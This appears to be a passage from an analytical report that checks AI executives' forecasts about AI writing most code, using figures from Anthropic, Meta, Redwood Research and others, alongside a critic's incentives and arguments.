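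New York State requires companies to disclose which of their layoffs were due to AI. A post by random walker cites this rule as evidence of "AI-washing", which means attributing layoffs to AI when they had other causes. Lying to a state government is riskier than stretching the truth in a press release, so these disclosures should be more reliable. But companies could underreport AI layoffs, since admitting to them may invite lawsuits and new laws. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's employees have already sued over the May layoffs, alleging that Meta used AI in the layoffs and that people on medical, parental or family leave were disproportionately likely to lose their jobs.

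### How much does a motive prove?

An executive's motive for making a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks a forecast has a 30 percent chance of being true. She also thinks the executive would be 90 percent likely to make it if it were true and, because he gains from it, 60 percent likely to make it even if it were false. After hearing him, she should raise her estimate to 0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39 percent. If he would make the forecast whether or not it were true, she should stay at 30 percent, but his motive alone is never a reason to go lower.

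Executives at AI labs also know things that outsiders don't, because they use new models before the public does and can see how customers use the current ones. This gives Amodei an advantage over Paulson in predicting what the next model will be able to do, but much less of one in predicting how many programmers a bank will want to employ.

Warnings about jobs can also lose a company money. Osmonbekov describes office workers who reject their employers' AI tools, and growing protests against data centres. Gergely argues that if Meta had carried out its plan, governments might have taxed AI use or tightened limits on layoffs. A chief executive who predicts mass unemployment is boasting that the product is powerful and admitting that it may do harm. The incentive argument is a good reason to distrust the boast, but the admission is harder to dismiss as salesmanship because it could cost the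 company money.

The practical response is to look for people with less to gain. In September 2025, Willison (2025) noted in *Armin Ronacher* that the claim that AI would write 90 percent of code had come mostly from people who sold AI tools. He took it more seriously when Ronacher, who created Flask and other widely used open-source software, said that AI had probably written more than 90 percent of one component at his new company. Ronacher also warned that agents make it easy to build systems that seem to work correctly but behave in unclear ways when they run. His experience with one component is weak evidence about the whole industry, but it is more useful than a vendor's claim.

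### Paulson's own interests

Paulson's opinions need checking by the same standard. Many of his viewers are programmers, who presumably like to hear that their skills will stay valuable, and he makes his living from their attention. He also tells beginners to learn hard skills, and he helps to sell that kind of training by making courses for Boot.dev, a site that teaches programming. The podcast's show notes describe taking Boot.dev's courses as "the best way to support me".

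He has had AI sponsors as well. In March 2025 he told Fridman that he had "only ever really done Kinesis", a keyboard maker, as a sponsor. He said he liked selling coffee because it couldn't lead anyone's startup to disaster, as a software product could. By June, The Standup carried ads for Bolt.new, an AI tool that builds applications from written instructions, and the company later advertised an awards ceremony on his Twitch channel. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored episodes between June 2025 and April 2026, in ads that called it "an actually useful application of AI". Dax and Adam, two of his partners in the coffee business, have also worked on OpenCode, a coding agent.

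The show notes don't list how much the sponsors paid, and none of the AI companies whose executives Paulson criticizes is among the sponsors. The sponsors' interests also conflict. Bolt.new benefits if people believe they can build software without learning to program, while Boot.dev, which sells programming courses, benefits if they believe they need to learn. CodeRabbit benefits when companies produce a lot of AI-written code but don't trust it. In March 2026, between two CodeRabbit advertisements, Paulson argued that developers who let agents fix everything were losing the ability to learn, which suited Boot.dev's business better than those of the sponsors selling AI.

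## How have the predictions turned out?

Amodei's 90 percent forecast came true at his own company, but up to a year after his deadline, and no published figure shows that it has come true for software as a whole. Zuckerberg's forecast is harder to judge, because whether an AI works like a mid-level engineer depends on how much supervision it gets, and Meta hasn't published how much of its engineering work is done by AI. Huang gave no deadline in 2024, and he now says that the number of programmers may rise.

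### Amodei's September 2025 deadline

Amodei's six-month deadline passed in September 2025. That month he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and complained that people thought his prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. He had never predicted that, so the complaint was fair. But a range of 70 to 90 percent left open whether he had been right. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

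Redwood Research examined these statements that month and concluded that the prediction had not come true, even at Anthropic. As an outsider, it relied partly on private conversations with employees to estimate that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines the company merged into its shared code. Only a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. The company-wide figure would come closer to 90 if it included all useful code, even scripts that are run once and thrown away, but few people would understand "the code" that way. In an NPR story that October, Anthropic's Cherny said that Claude Code wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage.

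Redwood took "three to six months" to mean a roughly 65 percent chance that it would happen within six months. A forecast at those odds should fail about one time in three, so the miss alone is weak evidence about Amodei's judgement. Redwood itself guessed that it would take 9 to 15 months, or between December 2025 and June 2026. It objected more strongly to Amodei calling the prediction true and then partly withdrawing that claim without correcting the record. It advised trusting Anthropic's precise written statements over his remarks in interviews.

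### When Anthropic reached 90 percent

By January 2026, some engineers at the leading labs were reporting that AI wrote all of their code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Cherny, who created the coding agent, as saying that he had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon said much the same about his own work. Cherny said the figure was "pretty much 100%" across Anthropic, but a company spokesperson put it at 70 to 90 percent.

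Anthropic later gave more precise figures. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Montoro (2026) reports in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that in October, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the September figure is much better evidence than a remark on a stage. But Anthropic didn't specify what it counts as a contribution, and this figure may not measure quite the same thing as the one for May.

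If the two are comparable, Anthropic passed 90 percent between May and September 2026, about 14 to 18 months after Amodei's talk. That was 8 to 12 months late, and at or beyond the late end of Redwood's range. His second forecast, that AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code by March 2026, had not come true across the company by that date, though he committed to very little by saying "may".

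Amodei still deserves some credit. Before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. He was predicting an enormous change when he spoke a few weeks later, and most of it happened within about a year. A sceptic who expected a share near Krishna's 20 to 30 percent would have been much further off about Anthropic.

### The share of all code

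Amodei's record is worse if he meant all code. The most recent industry-wide measurement in these reports is from a study in *Science*, which Nolan describes. It estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and a smaller share in other countries. The journal published the study in January 2026, so the code is older. The study covers only Python and leaves out the private code of banks, hospitals and most other employers.

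The share has almost certainly risen since. In a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the proportion of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. But a project counts whether an agent wrote one file or all of them, so the doubling doesn't show what share of code agents wrote.

Some observers think the wider claim may have come true anyway. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), John Gruber of Daring Fireball revisits Amodei's quotation, which he had saved for a year expecting to laugh at it. He concedes that AI may well have generated 90 percent or more of the lines of code written on 13 March 2026, and calls Amodei's remarks "too facile" rather than wrong. He gives no measurement, but his guess isn't absurd, because a few people running agents all day can produce more lines than many people typing. For the same reason, a high share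 of AI-generated lines wouldn't show that most programmers had stopped writing code.

### What 90 percent of the lines is worth

In February 2026, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his 90 percent prediction referred to lines of code, which he called "a very weak criterion". He said people had misheard him as saying that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He described a series of stages. AI first writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it. Next, it does 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. In the last stage, demand for software engineers falls by 90 percent, which he said he does expect.

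The explanation fits what he said in March 2025, when he listed the work that programmers would still have to do. But it doesn't show that the prediction came true by his deadline, because Redwood had counted lines too. He also said he had made the prediction "eight or nine months ago" when it had been eleven, which would move the deadline from September to the end of 2025.

Others had already argued about whether counting lines of code was a fair test. In a thread called *Dario Amodei* on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum, one participant marked the prediction "False in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines was not a relevant metric. Another replied that lines were a natural measure of the amount of code, even if they measured productivity badly. The second reading is closer to Amodei's words, but the first is closer to what people worried about their jobs wanted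 to know.

The two can differ widely. Consider again a hypothetical engineer who spends 30 percent of the week writing code. If AI removes 90 percent of that work, it saves 27 percent of the engineer's time, and output rises to at most about 1.37 times its original level. If checking the AI's code takes up a tenth of the original week, that limit falls to about 1.2 times.

The limit rises when agents also take on testing, debugging and reviewing. Suppose those tasks fill another 40 percent of the engineer's time and agents save 90 percent of that time too. The total saving is then 63 percent, and output can rise to about 2.7 times its original level. Meta (2026) describes agents that do some of this work. When the company's software slows down, an agent finds the functions responsible, traces the change that caused the problem, writes a fix and sends it to the engineer who made the change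 for review. In a related system, engineers ask an agent to carry out a proposed improvement, then spend minutes reviewing the result instead of hours investigating.

Estimates of Anthropic's productivity gain vary with the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company acknowledged that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. When it polled 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. If writing code takes 30 percent of the time, AI that only writes code cannot produce even a fourfold gain. Either agents had taken over much of the other work, or staff were counting things they would not have bothered to build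 before, or they were overestimating.

By the third quarter, the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If that measured productivity, engineers would be finishing a year's work in about eight days, which nobody at Anthropic seems to have claimed. The company's estimate of Claude's share of the work is far lower than Claude's share of the code. In September it estimated that Claude was doing 26 percent of the work of developing new models, up from almost nothing in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026). That work includes research as well as programming, but the figure is still a much closer measure of Amodei's later stages than a count of lines is.

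Programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The story on Michigan Public cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced open-source programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools although they had expected to be faster. In a Danish survey, software engineers said AI saved them 6.5 percent of their time. Both results predate the agents of late 2025, so they are weak evidence about current productivity, but METR's is still a reason to check self-reports. When his host raised the METR study in February, Amodei answered that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it could see the results in its model launches. He put the total speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. He seems to have meant the company's overall progress. That also depends on computing power and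 experiments, so the figure can be right even if individual engineers produce several times as much.

### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

Zuckerberg told investors only that 2025 would be the year "when it becomes possible to build" such an agent, according to the transcript in Fortune (2025). That prediction could be correct even if neither Meta nor anyone else was using one by December.

He was about right if we consider only who writes the code. By the end of 2025, Cherny and others were handing all of their coding to agents. But Cherny still checked the code, and said in February 2026 that AI had not reached the point where people could be "totally hands-off", as Munis (2026) reports in *'It's going to be painful for a lot of people'*. Nolan cites Karpathy's assessment that models made "subtle conceptual errors", overcomplicated programs and left unused code behind. The need for review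 doesn't by itself prove the prediction wrong, because colleagues also review a human mid-level engineer's code. But they don't usually expect to find that the engineer misunderstood the task. At the end of 2025, an agent was faster and more knowledgeable than a mid-level engineer, but less dependable.

In the summer of 2026, Meta was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding, and it asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with its in-house agent to help improve its models, according to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Küstür's *Mark Zuckerberg AI ajanlarının yavaş ilerlediğini söyledi* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg told employees in early July that agents had not advanced as fast as expected. At the end of the month, he told investors that coding was "the first real agentic market", partly because programmers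 are "willing to do the work to make it work", according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). This suggests that the agents still needed more help from their users than a good mid-level engineer would.

The share of Meta's engineering that AI does remains unknown. The figures in circulation are targets, which People Matters' *Meta sets AI coding targets, with some teams aiming for 75% usage* traces to internal documents that Business Insider reviewed. According to Republic World's *After 700 Layoffs at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg Now Sets Bizarre Targets*, core product teams were to have AI assist with about 55 percent of code changes by late 2025. One infrastructure team had a target of 50 to 80 percent by early 2026, and in another division 65 percent of engineers were to write more than 75 percent of their code with AI by the middle of that year.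 Targets don't measure how much code AI wrote, and "assisted" may also cover a change in which AI supplied one line. These numbers therefore can't confirm Zuckerberg's forecasts that AI might do half the development on one project by about April 2026 and write most of Meta's code by that autumn.

Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said on a call in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that output from "power users" had risen 80 percent in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Zuckerberg said on the same call that very talented individuals were finishing projects that used to need big teams. Both claims can be true if such projects are rare. A 30 percent gain is large by the standards of most industries, but far below the "5X productivity" that one Meta executive had demanded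 of his department in 2025. The figures are also weak evidence of how many engineers Meta needs, since the power users may have been the strongest engineers before they had agents.

### Huang and the number of programmers

In March 2026, Fridman asked Huang whether the number of programmers in the world might increase. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* records that he said yes. He defined coding today as "simply specifying", or telling the computer what to build, which makes that answer almost automatic. He said the number of people who can do this had just gone "from 30 million to probably 1 billion", and that every carpenter would be a coder in the future. By this definition, the number of programmers could rise thirtyfold even if companies dismissed half of their software engineers.

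This continues what Huang said in Dubai about everyone being a programmer, but he has softened what he said about learning to program. When Fridman said there was still value in knowing programming languages and the principles of designing large systems, Huang agreed. He then described the skill of deciding how much to specify, so he may have been agreeing with something slightly different.

Huang also made a prediction that outsiders can check: Nvidia will employ more software engineers. He reasoned that coding is a task, while an engineer's purpose is to solve problems. He compared engineers to radiologists, whose numbers grew even after computers became superhuman at reading scans, because hospitals could then treat more patients. The comparison holds only if demand grows faster than productivity, and growth in radiology doesn't establish that the same will happen in software. Huang acknowledged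 that people whose job is the task are very likely to face disruption.

In May, Huang argued that the world needed a trillion lines of code, not a fixed billion a day, and estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in the last few years. Fortune also reported that data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. This is evidence against an imminent collapse of the profession. But hiring data measure employers' demand, not how many people have jobs, and an employer can advertise for experienced engineers while cutting junior jobs.

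That seems to be roughly what has happened. The NPR story on Michigan Public reported in October 2025 that the number of the most junior software engineers had fallen, and Nolan wrote three months later that openings for entry-level engineers had fallen as AI wrote more code. Nolan cautions that AI may not be the cause, because other factors also affect hiring. Neither gives a number, and payroll figures by age would be a better test than job adverts. A growing total does little to help beginners, though, if the growth is in jobs that require five years' experience.

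Cherny went further than Huang in February 2026, predicting that the title "software engineer" would start to disappear by the end of the year and be replaced by "builder". In October, his employer still used the word "engineer" when it reported its code output per engineer.

### Is coding "solved"?

In a video of 12 June 2026, Paulson attacked Cherny's claim that coding is solved. For this video, the report again relies solely on the machine-generated record from YouTube Summaries, so the dates below need checking against the recording. Cherny had said he no longer prompted Claude himself but wrote loops that prompted it until it met a set goal. He thought the hard parts were now infrastructure, hardware and user feedback. Paulson called the claim a lie, by which he meant either deliberate deception or a belief so strong that the believer rejects contrary evidence.

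His evidence was that Claude Code's display flickered. Users reported the fault on GitHub in April 2025, and many duplicate reports followed. On 17 December, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the display code and reduced the flicker by about 85 percent. It withdrew the changes the next day to keep the product stable over the holidays. On 1 April 2026, Cherny released an optional "no flicker mode", which uses a separate screen buffer, as the text editor Vim does.

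The example is a good one because showing text in a terminal is a software problem, so Anthropic couldn't blame a shortage of chips. The company also had its own best models, engineers who knew the product, and a strong reason to fix a fault that its customers saw every day. If "solved" means that AI can now promptly fix any ordinary software fault, one such bug is enough to refute the claim.

The flicker bug doesn't show how often agents fail, however, or whether engineers working without AI would have fixed it sooner. Human teams have also left bugs open for years, sometimes because other work mattered more. Anthropic may have put other work first here, although the rewrite and its withdrawal suggest that the problem was also hard. Measuring progress would require data on how long Anthropic takes to fix bugs of a given severity, and whether that time has fallen since agents took over the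 coding. The bug also dates from a period that ended in April 2026, and later models may be better at this kind of work.

Paulson also argued that if coding were solved, nobody would need feature flags, which are switches that let a company turn new code on for some users and not others. This argument is less convincing, because a company might release perfectly correct code gradually when it doesn't know whether people will like the change. He had stronger evidence in the "mysterious error messages" that Anthropic was still working to reduce in May, and in repeated reports of users seeing output from other people's sessions, a serious problem if confirmed. He accepted that AI had greatly increased the amount of code people produce, and thought that worth celebrating. But he complained that the word "solved" led developers to put unreviewed code into products and to feel that their work was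 meaningless.
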